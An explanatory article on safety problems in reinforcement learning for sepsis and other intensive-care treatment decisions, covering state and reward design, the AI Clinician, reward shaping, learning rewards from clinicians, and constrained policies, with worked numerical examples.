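# Safety problems in reinforcement learning for clinical treatment decisions

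## How does a program learn a treatment policy from patient records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the rule for choosing actions that gives the best result over a whole sequence of decisions, even if a single step brings no visible benefit. Many medical problems involve such sequences. A doctor who treats HIV, epilepsy or circulatory failure chooses a treatment, watches the response and chooses again, and each choice changes both the patient's condition and the options that remain. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, contrast this with the more common medical uses of artificial intelligence, which make a one-time prediction. Hospitals now store millions of these treatment sequences with their outcomes, and researchers hope a program could learn from these records a better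 rule than the one clinicians follow today.

### Sepsis as the working example

Most of this research has concerned sepsis, life-threatening organ failure set off by an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, puts the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Besides antibiotics, patients with sepsis often need support for their circulation. Intravenous fluids add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors (usually norepinephrine first) raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little support leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs.

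How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, remains uncertain. The online edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, followed by vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for that volume and very low for that order of treatment. For patients whose organs still lack blood afterwards, it suggests using fluid either liberally or restrictively, depending on the patient and the hospital. Clinicians' treatment decisions therefore vary a good deal, and a program that learns from records needs this variation because it can only compare treatments that patients received.

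Doctors use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to measure how badly a patient's organs are failing. The score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient (*Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, 2026). A revision, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025 (*Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, 2026), so the earlier sepsis studies used the original.

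The patient records usually come from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public, de-identified database from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III, the third version, holds 61,532 admissions from 2001 to 2012. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) introduced its successor in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. MIMIC-IV has 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3* (2026). *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still tests a new algorithm on the MIMIC-III sepsis patients.

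### States, actions and rewards

To train a program to choose treatments, researchers first divide the illness into time steps. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, did this for 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 47 features for each patient and a decision every four hours. The *state* is the summary of the patient's condition available to the program at a decision point, including age, blood pressure and laboratory values. The *action* is the treatment for the next four hours. In this study, fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions.

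The program cannot choose antibiotics or anything else outside its list of treatments, and this restriction can affect what it recommends. In one experiment, researchers let a program decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube), and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed additional care, but intubation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

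After each action, the patient moves to a new state. The probabilities of this *transition* depend on the old state and the treatment. The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities once the current state is known. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that this restricts little in principle, since a designer can always put more of the history into the state. In practice, someone has to decide what to include, such as whether the program needs the last vasopressor dose, the cumulative dose, or every dose with its time.

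The learned policy can depend heavily on how patients' measurements are grouped into states. In a 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the measurements into 100 groups, treated each group as a state and learned a policy. They repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original one only 26 per cent of the time, give or take 5 points. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. The patients and the learning method were the same throughout, so a clinician would have had little reason to prefer one policy's advice to another's.

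The *reward* is a number that scores one step. In sepsis studies it is often zero until the end, then positive if the patient survives and negative if not. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole illness, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ close to 1, a death on the tenth day counts almost as heavily as a death on the first. A *policy* is a rule that says which treatment to give in each state. The clinicians' own pattern of treatment, which produced the records, is also a policy, called the *behaviour policy*. Most learning methods try to estimate the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the patient is in state s, receives treatment a now, and is treated according to a given policy from then on.

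### The Bellman equation, with a small example

Q-values at one step depend on values at the next, and the Bellman equation states how:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient moves to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. If later treatment follows the best possible policy, V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′.

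A two-step case makes this concrete; all its numbers are invented. A patient has low blood pressure, and the doctor can give a vasopressor or fluids. The vasopressor stabilises such a patient with probability 0.6, and fluids do so with probability 0.5. At the second step the best available treatment gives a stable patient a 0.9 chance of survival and an unstable patient a 0.5 chance. Let survival earn a reward of 1 and death 0, and leave out discounting (γ = 1), so that a Q-value is just a probability of survival. Then:

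Q(low pressure, vasopressor) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Q(low pressure, fluids) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The learned policy gives the vasopressor. Neither treatment earns a reward at the first step, so their Q-values differ only because one is more likely to stabilise the patient. The vasopressor's Q-value of 0.74 also assumes good care later. If poorer treatment cut an unstable patient's chance from 0.5 to 0.4, that Q-value would fall to 0.70 even though the drug worked as well as before. The ranking also depends on a modest difference between two estimated probabilities. If the vasopressor actually stabilised only 40 per cent of patients, its true Q-value would be 0.66 and the program would be recommending the worse treatment.

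A program can estimate its probabilities by counting outcomes. If 200 patients in the records received a vasopressor in this state and 120 of them stabilised, the estimated probability of stabilising is 0.6. The program can then use policy iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to all states, alternately recalculating the values and improving the policy until neither changes. Q-learning needs no table of probabilities. It starts with guessed values and adjusts them slightly after each recorded step. Suppose the current guess for the vasopressor is 0.70 and each correction covers a tenth of the gap between the guess and the value implied by the outcome. A patient who becomes stable moves the guess to 0.70 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.70) = 0.72, and one who stays unstable moves it to 0.68. Over many patients the guess settles around 0.74. When there are too many states to list, researchers replace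 the table of Q-values with a fitted function, often a neural network.

Riachi and colleagues write that Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy only if every treatment occurs in every state infinitely often. Hospital records never come close to meeting this condition.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system built this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It now matters mainly because so many later researchers copied its design or criticized it.

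The team learned the policy from MIMIC-III, using 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units, and tested it on a separate American database, the eICU Research Institute Database (eRI), using 79,073 admissions to 128 units. For each patient, they extracted 48 variables in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They excluded patients from whom doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because the doctors were no longer trying to help these patients survive and including their decisions would have distorted the learned policy.

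A clustering algorithm sorted the measurements into 750 patient states, and the team added two end states, death and discharge. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The highest fluid level was more than 530 millilitres in four hours. The team then counted transitions in 80 per cent of the MIMIC-III patients and dropped any that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program could choose only among treatments that clinicians had given reasonably often. The reward at the end of the sequence was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. Policy iteration, with a discount factor of 0.99, then computed the policy with the highest expected total reward.

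In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called the four-hour step "quite coarse" but defended it as a compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change. They rewarded 90-day survival because they considered it to be what matters to patients. To check the transition model, they used it to generate 2.5 million imaginary patient histories under the clinicians' policy, and 22.47 per cent of these ended in death, against 22.5 per cent in reality. The match is close, but it concerns the treatments clinicians favoured, and the model could still be wrong about combinations they seldom chose.

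The team built 500 versions of the model from different groupings of patients and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. On the eRI patients, they estimated a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's, on the scale from −100 to +100. The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. It would have put patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, whereas clinicians did so 17 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's recommendations. In the abstract, the team claims that the value of the program's choices is "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

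These values can be roughly converted into death rates. Hospital mortality among the eRI patients was 16.4 per cent, which gives an average undiscounted return of about 67. If their records averaged about fourteen steps, as the Boston records did, discounting lowers this to about 58, close to the estimate for clinicians. By the same calculation, a group with no deaths would score about 87, so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality between 1 and 2 per cent. That would be an extraordinary gain from adjusting the doses of two familiar treatments, and critics soon disputed the evaluation method behind the estimate.

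The 2018 paper calls for prospective trials, and in the 2019 reply Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device that recommends doses directly.

### Why the program cannot experiment

Reinforcement learning became known through games and simulated robotics, where a program can fail and start again many times. Such programs explore deliberately, for instance by sometimes taking a random action instead of the one that currently looks best. In intensive care, this would mean giving a patient a random dose of norepinephrine to learn its effect. Riachi and colleagues call evaluating policies on patients infeasible or even unethical in many applications, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports no test on live patients.

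The learning is *offline*, which means the program learns from a fixed set of records and cannot add to it. If it overestimates the benefit of some rare combination of doses, it cannot try that combination on patients during training and correct the error. In a game, the program would make the same kind of mistake, lose a few rounds and correct its estimate.

Statisticians studied sequential treatment before most computer scientists took an interest in medicine. They call a plan for such treatment a *dynamic treatment regime*, and James Robins and Susan Murphy developed much of the theory from the 1980s onwards. *A scoping review of studies using observational data* (2021) describes a regime as a set of decision rules, each of which takes the patient's history so far and returns the next treatment. In reinforcement learning, this is called a policy. Both fields also use Q-learning. *Who will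 benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*, a reanalysis of a psychiatric trial, uses a version that works backwards by regression. It first estimates the best rule for the last stage of treatment, then the best rule for the stage before, assuming that the last-stage rule will be followed. The two-step example above follows the same order, with 0.9 and 0.5 calculated before 0.74 and 0.70.

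The difference lies mostly in the data. Statisticians prefer the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, which assigns treatment at random at every decision point. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2026) calls this design the gold standard for evaluating regimes. The I-SPY2 trial has two decision points. A sepsis patient with 25 options at each of eighteen four-hour steps has more than 10²⁵ possible treatment sequences, too many for any trial to spread patients across. Researchers who want fine-grained policies therefore use patient records, in which doctors chose the treatments for their own reasons. The scoping review stresses that estimates from such data have a causal meaning only under certain conditions, and these conditions apply to neural networks as much as to regressions.

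### Where the dangers come from

A treatment policy learned from patient records can be unsafe for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is a poorly chosen reward. Gottesman and colleagues warned in their 2019 guidelines that a program rewarded only for blood pressure may reach its target through excessive doses of vasopressors that harm the patient in the long term. More data would not help, because the program would still be pursuing the reward its designers chose.

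A different kind of error occurs when the records lack examples of a treatment choice. In the 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but the records contained no comparable patients who had gone without it. Minimal treatment therefore looked better because it had no recorded bad outcomes in this group. The advice was absurd even though the reward, survival, was the right one.

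Missing information can mislead a program even about common treatments. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often. If the doctor acted on something the database lacks, such as the look of the patient's skin, an analysis may attribute deaths from the illness to the treatment. Timestamps can cause a subtler error, because a database may list a laboratory result at the time the blood was drawn, although the doctor saw it later. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the AI Clinician had access to some values before the clinicians could have known them.

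Before anyone tries a new policy, researchers have to estimate its results from patients whose doctors were following a different one, and the estimate can have all the faults already described. Even a sound policy with a sound estimate still has to work in practice, where the hospital may have different patients and habits and clinicians are free to disregard the policy's advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV to study what clinicians do with such advice.

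## Which outcome should be rewarded, and what does the wrong reward teach?

Designers must express the aim of treatment as a number before learning can start. They can score how the illness ended, or they can score measurements along the way, such as blood pressure, the SOFA score and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). Many sepsis studies combine the two, and small changes in the combination can change which policy ranks best.

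### Rewarding the final outcome

Survival is the obvious outcome to reward, but researchers define it differently. The AI Clinician's reward counted deaths within 90 days of admission, which occurred in about 22.5 per cent of its Boston patients. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) counts only deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, which occurred in 1,881 of 19,611 sepsis patients from the same database, or fewer than 10 per cent. The two groups of patients were not identical, but the definitions also matter, since a patient who went home and died a month later counts as a death only under the first. Hospital mortality also misses some deaths, because a patient who moves to a hospice leaves the hospital alive.

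A reward for survival stays close to the clinical goal, whatever the cut-off. Riachi and colleagues consider such all-or-nothing rewards simpler than rewards based on SOFA and less prone to misspecification. However, they carry little information. If a patient's treatment involves eighteen decisions, made four hours apart, the only reward comes at the end, and it does not show which decisions helped or harmed the patient.

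Survival is also a noisy reward, because age and other diseases affect it whatever the doses. Suppose 80 per cent of patients survive on one treatment and 78 per cent on another. A randomised trial with the usual error rates would need about 6,500 patients in each group to detect the difference. The AI Clinician had to compare up to 25 treatments in each of 750 patient states, using 17,083 admissions in all.

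### Rewarding measurements along the way

SOFA scores and lactate levels can change within hours, so they give feedback on each decision. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA, on the grounds that the score is more suitable for judging sequences of treatment than the final outcome alone.

A treatment can improve a measurement without helping the patient. Gottesman and colleagues therefore warn against rewarding blood pressure alone, since a higher vasopressor dose can improve the reading without getting more blood to the organs. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) defined seven rewards from combinations of SOFA, blood pressure, lactate and other measurements. They concede that the usual indicators reflect short-term effects and do not necessarily track mortality.

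A reward can also go wrong by measuring something the program can't influence. Riachi and colleagues discuss a system for choosing which blood tests to order, whose reward fell when a patient's SOFA score rose. Ordering a test doesn't change the score, but doctors test very sick patients more often, so frequent testing looked harmful in the records.

Hospitals have good reasons to want shorter stays, but rewarding a policy for them can teach it to discharge patients too early. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *IntelliLung* when they designed a reward for ventilator settings. They gave up to 1 point per step for keeping blood oxygen, acidity and other values in safe ranges. A policy could then earn more by keeping the patient on the ventilator, so they subtracted 1 point per step. Because that penalty favours removing the breathing tube too soon, they also added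 a score for ventilator-free days, usually out of 28 or 30, which stops counting if doctors have to put the tube back.

Even this score involves contestable choices. With a 28-day limit, a hypothetical patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20 scores 15, while one who needs the ventilator for 20 days and survives scores 8. The team chose this version to distinguish patients who die after leaving the ventilator from those who die on it, whereas other researchers give 0 to anyone who dies before day 28. The team also gave the score as a reward at every step instead of once at the end. Without discounting, a survivor's total reward is then proportional to days on the ventilator multiplied by days off it, which is largest at 14 days of ventilation. This restores part of the incentive to prolong treatment, by an amount that depends on the weights and the discount factor.

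### How a small bonus changes the choice

An invented example shows how little it takes for a proxy to override survival. Policy A keeps blood pressure on target 95 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of its patients survive. Policy B keeps it on target 75 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent survive. The designers pay 1 for survival and add w times the share of time on target:

A: 0.70 + 0.95w

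B: 0.80 + 0.75w

Policy A gains 0.20w on blood pressure, where w is the weight on that goal, and loses 0.10 on survival, so it earns more total reward than the alternative once w exceeds 0.5. Ten more patients in every hundred die under policy A, but a designer who sets w to 1 because both goals seem important will end up with it.

Rewards given at every step easily reach this threshold. A bonus of 0.05 for each four-hour step on target adds up to w = 0.9 over eighteen steps, even though each bonus is tiny compared with the reward for survival. Designers cannot simply choose a safe weight, because the threshold depends on the survival rates of untried policies.

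### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a way to give feedback at every step without this risk. Riachi and colleagues describe it, following a proof that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designers choose a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state looks; it could be an estimate of the risk of death, or simply minus the SOFA score. (In *medR* (2026), a language model writes the potential function.) At each step they add this bonus to the ordinary reward:

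F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. Over an illness with n steps, the bonuses contribute this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same discount and opposite signs, so these terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designers set the potential of the end states (death and discharge) to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on how ill the patient was at the start. Later treatment can't change that, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

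In an example with two invented patients, the potential is minus the SOFA score and γ = 1. The first patient's score goes from 8 to 6, then to 9, and the patient dies. The bonuses are +2, −3 and, on entering the end state, +9, for a total of 8. The second patient's score goes from 8 to 4 to 2, and the patient leaves hospital. These bonuses are +4, +2 and +2, which also total 8, so only the survival reward differs between the two patients. The bonus changes only when the feedback arrives, which is useful because a program with few records learns faster from early signals. If the designers leave out the final bonus, the totals become −1 and +6, and the policy is rewarded for a low final SOFA score as well as for survival.

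### The SOFA and lactate reward, term by term

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, proposed the reward that many later sepsis studies copied. They used 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III and gave +15 if the patient survived the intensive-care stay and −15 if not. At every earlier step the reward was:

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

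The square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tanh function barely changes small numbers and compresses large ones, so its value stays between −1 and 1. The team chose the weights, and the cap on lactate, to keep these intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. Riachi and colleagues note that the formula doesn't meet the shaping condition. Each term fails it in a different way.

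The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score cannot be derived from any potential function. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus sums to zero whenever a patient returns to an earlier state. Under this reward, a patient whose score runs 6, 6, 6 receives a total of −0.05, while one whose score runs 6, 7, 6 receives zero, because the penalty for getting worse and the reward for recovering cancel out. The reward therefore favours a relapse followed by recovery over stability. Raghu and colleagues describe their reward as penalising high SOFA scores, but the penalty for an unchanged score is the same at 1 as at 20.

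The term for changes in SOFA comes much closer to a proper potential-based bonus. With γ = 1, it matches one whose potential is −0.125 times the score, except that a proper bonus would also add back 0.125 for each point of the final score. Without that correction, a final score ten points lower adds 1.25 to the total reward. Survival rather than death adds 30 (from −15 to +15), so 1.25 is equivalent to about 4 percentage points in the probability of survival. With γ below 1, the term also includes a small extra penalty at every step for being ill.

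Lactate causes the largest departure. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 millimoles per litre in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four (again invented). The jump carries a penalty of 2.0 and each fall a reward of 1.52. Lactate ends where it began, but the return has risen by 4.1, as much as nearly 14 percentage points of survival would add. This happens because the cap greatly reduces the penalty for the jump but only slightly reduces the rewards for the slow decline. The rewards and penalties for changes of a few tenths nearly cancel, so the distortion comes from patients with large swings, who tend to be the sickest.

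Doctors may have no treatment that would produce such a path on purpose. But the program learns from recorded returns, so whatever treatment these patients happened to receive gets some of the credit for their extra points.

Other studies use different weights or measurements. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every SOFA point at each step and 1 for every point of increase, and uses a final reward of ±25. If a patient's score stays at 10, this subtracts 1 from the reward at each step. *ClinSDT* (2026) rewards only decreases in SAPS-II, another severity score. Apart from a mild discount, these decreases add up to the first score minus the last, so death affects the reward only through the last recorded score.

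*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewards a fall in the patient's risk of death, which a separate model predicts from current measurements. Riachi and colleagues object that this prediction depends on how clinicians treated such patients. If patients in a given state usually did well because doctors promptly raised the vasopressor dose, the model predicts a low risk of death for that state. A policy that brings patients to that state and then withholds the drug still receives the reward.

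*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) includes brain injury in its reward for treating children on ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The reward adds the change in a stability score to a brain term, which is negative for new or lasting injury, positive for recovery and zero for staying well. The stability term has the form of a potential-based reward with γ = 1. The brain term is sound only if the penalty for an injury is larger than the reward for recovering from it. Otherwise, a child who is injured and recovers scores at least as high on that term as one who was never injured.

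### Studies that vary the reward

The most direct evidence comes from studies that train policies on the same patients under different rewards. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) used 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV to train and test policies that set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One reward penalised only the patient's reported pain, and the other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge. For each patient in the test set, the study measured how closely the clinicians' doses had agreed with each policy.

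Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The researchers traced the difference to patients with many other diseases, the most vulnerable group, for whom adding one term to the reward changed the recommended doses. These correlations don't prove that the pain-only policy would cause deaths, since people with many diseases die more often under any treatment.

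*DeepEN* (2025) trained a tube-feeding system on data from 11,378 intensive-care patients and scaled the intermediate rewards so that their total for the median patient was a set fraction of the survival reward, from 0 to 0.5. Estimated mortality was lowest at 0.2. Larger fractions drew the policy away from survival, and smaller ones gave the physiological signals less influence. Increasing a bonus that meets the shaping condition doesn't change the best policy, so either these rewards didn't meet it or the learning was far from exact.

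The broadest comparison is by Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV and trained the same algorithm with four rewards: survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, survival with NEWS2 (a warning score based on vital signs), and a reward learned from discharge summaries. They first checked how well each patient's total reward tracked other outcomes. For days alive without organ support in the first week, the correlations were:

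| Reward | Correlation with days free of organ support | Correlation with death |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 |
| Survival alone | 0.38 | −0.64 |
| Survival, SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 |
| Survival and NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 |

Adding SOFA and lactate to a reward based on survival made it a worse guide to recovery, even though they are usually added to give faster feedback on recovery. NEWS2 did worse on both counts.

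Comparing the four policies is harder because each policy's estimated return is on its own scale. Tan and colleagues instead measured how far clinicians' doses were from those each policy recommended, and related that distance to patient outcomes. For the learned reward's policy, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death, and the figures for the survival and SOFA-lactate policies were almost the same. Distance from the learned reward's policy had the strongest association with organ-support-free days. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

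The team also reports that patients whose treatment differed greatly from this policy's advice received much more fluid and vasopressor, and concludes that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. But if a policy recommends low doses, any patient who received high doses will necessarily have been treated differently from its advice. The result reflects what the policy recommends and can't show that patients would do as well if treated that way.

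### Discounting, horizon and weights as value judgements

The discount factor, γ, determines how much a later death counts against an earlier benefit, and its effect depends on the length of a time step. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, an outcome three days ahead keeps 83 per cent of its weight and one ten days ahead keeps 55 per cent. With hourly steps, the figures are 49 and 9 per cent.

Romero-Hernández and Camara used hourly steps and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. They gave death ten times the weight of a whole stay at the highest pain score. Without discounting, eliminating the worst possible pain for an entire stay would therefore justify up to ten extra deaths per hundred patients. But viewed from the first hour of a ten-day stay, discounting shrinks the penalty for a death at the end to 9 per cent of its full value, and the total penalty for pain only to 38 per cent, because much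 of the pain comes early. The same relief would then justify about 42 extra deaths per hundred, which is not apparent from the weights alone.

Designers can postpone choosing weights by keeping the goals separate. Riachi and colleagues describe methods that discard an option only if another is better on every goal, and let the clinician choose among the rest. In the blood-pressure example, both policies would remain because A is better on pressure and B is better on survival. The clinician could see this trade-off but would still have to choose between them.

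### Treatment burden, quality of life and refusal

A reward based only on survival gives the same score to a patient who walks home and one who leaves on a permanent ventilator. Tan and colleagues base their learned reward on a five-point scale that separates these outcomes. Survival with good recovery scores 5, partial recovery 4, and survival with severe lasting damage 3. Death after a long decline scores 2, and sudden death, which better care might have prevented, scores 1. The scale ranks any survival above any death, however dependent the survivor, and a prolonged death above a sudden one, though some patients would reverse both rankings.

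Refusal of treatment is even harder to score properly. On the same scale, a plan for hospice care or against escalating treatment counts strongly towards a 3, so a patient's own decision to stop can count as a poor result. A pure survival reward penalizes the death of a patient who declined a ventilator as heavily as a death from a dosing error. The AI Clinician's designers avoided this by leaving out patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, but the policy then can't learn from those patients when to stop.

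A penalty for unwanted treatment would not always stop the policy from recommending it, because a large enough gain in predicted survival outweighs any fixed penalty. When a competent patient refuses a treatment, giving it is no longer permitted, so the designers have to remove it from the policy's options for that patient, whatever its Q-value.

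## Can clinicians' judgement or fixed safety limits fill the gaps in a reward?

A refusal of treatment is easy to turn into a rule because the patient has said what is off limits. Most clinical aims are harder to state. Clinicians weigh them daily without putting numbers on them, so some researchers try to infer the reward from clinicians' decisions. Others keep an imperfect reward and add safety limits, while a third group asks a language model to draft a better reward. A fourth group tries only to identify dangerous treatments instead of looking for the best one.

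### Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes the policy that earns the most under a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead searches for a reward under which the policy seen in the records would be the best, or nearly so.

Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. A more serious problem is that different aims can lead to the same decisions for the recorded patients. Suppose doctors always start norepinephrine when mean blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg. A reward for keeping pressure above 65, for survival, or for following the hospital's protocol would explain this. For a patient whose pressure is 70 but whose organs still get too little blood, only the survival reward gives any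 reason to do more. If the records contain few such patients, they don't provide enough evidence to identify the right reward.

Inverse methods usually also assume that clinicians chose almost perfectly. If doctors habitually gave too much fluid, the best-fitting reward will be higher for giving fluid, and a policy trained on it will repeat the habit. Missing data can also distort the reward. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a dataset that lacks blood pressure although the doctors could see it. Two patients with identical records may have rightly received different treatment because their blood pressure differed, but the reward has to be fitted without that information.

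Copying only the doctors whose patients survived can still reproduce poor treatment decisions. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes clinical records as a mixture in which some clinicians intervene at the right moment and others act late or inconsistently, even among patients who survived septic shock.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based methods make a weaker assumption. They need to know only which of two treatment histories was better, and neither has to be ideal. The usual model turns the difference in total reward into a probability:

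P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If history A's reward is 2 points higher than history B's, the model assigns an 88 per cent probability to A ranking higher. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons. Tan and colleagues chose this approach for their discharge summaries because it can learn from imperfect treatment.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes taking these comparisons from cases where clinicians override a program's advice. The aim is for overrides to become rarer as the program learns from the clinicians' judgement. However, overrides would also become rarer if clinicians stopped checking the advice, and an override can reflect local habit rather than better judgement.

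In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated their comparisons from a rule based on signs of a bad decision, which they defined with clinical experts. They applied it to 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. In the better-performing version, each four-hour step scores one point if the SOFA score rose, one if lactate rose and exceeded 2, and one if mean blood pressure fell below 65. A decision counts as bad if its score exceeds the average for patients in a similar state.

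The team then trained three policies. The first imitates the bad decisions, the second imitates the remaining decisions while steering away from the bad ones, and the third is an equal mixture of the first two. The team applied all three to the same recorded patient states and fitted a reward that ranks the second policy's choices highest, then the mixture's, then the first policy's. It then used Q-learning with this reward to train the final policy. Estimated mortality under this policy was 11.87 per cent, compared with 14.76 per cent for the best competing method and 21.36 per cent for the clinicians.

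These estimates deserve little confidence. All seven learned policies in the comparison had lower estimated mortality than the clinicians, but four of them also had a lower estimated return, so at least one of the two measures must be misleading. The estimate for the final policy also carries only as much information as 860 of the 37,915 recorded treatment decisions in the test set.

A weakness of the rule is that it labels a decision by what happened next. In a group of similar patients with an average score of 0.4, a single worsening measurement marks a decision as bad, even if the patient would have deteriorated under any treatment. Experts don't have to decide how many points each measurement is worth, but they still choose the measurements and cut-offs that define a bad decision. Here they chose SOFA, lactate and blood pressure, the same proxies that cause problems in hand-written rewards.

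### Putting a limit on average harm

Designers can also leave the reward alone and restrict how the policy may earn it. A *constrained decision process* adds a second number to each step, the cost c, which measures something undesirable such as a high dose. The policy must maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit κ (kappa):

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ κ

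The E stands for an average over patients, so a policy can satisfy the constraint while overdosing some of them. In an invented example with a single decision, the constraint limits the average norepinephrine dose to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A policy gives 95 patients a dose of 0.1 and the other five a dose of 1.5. The average is 0.17, which satisfies the constraint, although five patients receive several times the usual dose. Limiting the number of overdoses instead helps only partly, because the same policy would still satisfy a limit of 5 overdoses per 100 patients.

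With a per-action ban, the designers delete every dose above a limit, say 1, from the program's options, as they would a treatment the patient has refused. A large negative reward instead leaves the dose available but penalises it. Suppose survival earns 100 points and an overdose loses 10. The program will then recommend the overdose whenever it predicts that the dose will raise the chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. If only three recorded patients in some state received such a dose and all three lived, the predicted gain may be far larger. The penalty therefore fails where the program's estimate is most likely to be wrong. A penalty of more than 100 would act as a ban, provided the program had learned its Q-values accurately.

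Most algorithms for constrained processes turn the limit into a penalty anyway. They subtract λ (lambda) times the cost from the return and adjust λ during training until the estimated average cost meets the limit. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) tested one such algorithm on 100 randomly generated simulated problems. It often broke the constraints, particularly when it had little data. The algorithm's theoretical guarantee depends on how well the recorded treatment covers the situations that other policies could lead to, and poor coverage can make the guarantee meaningless.

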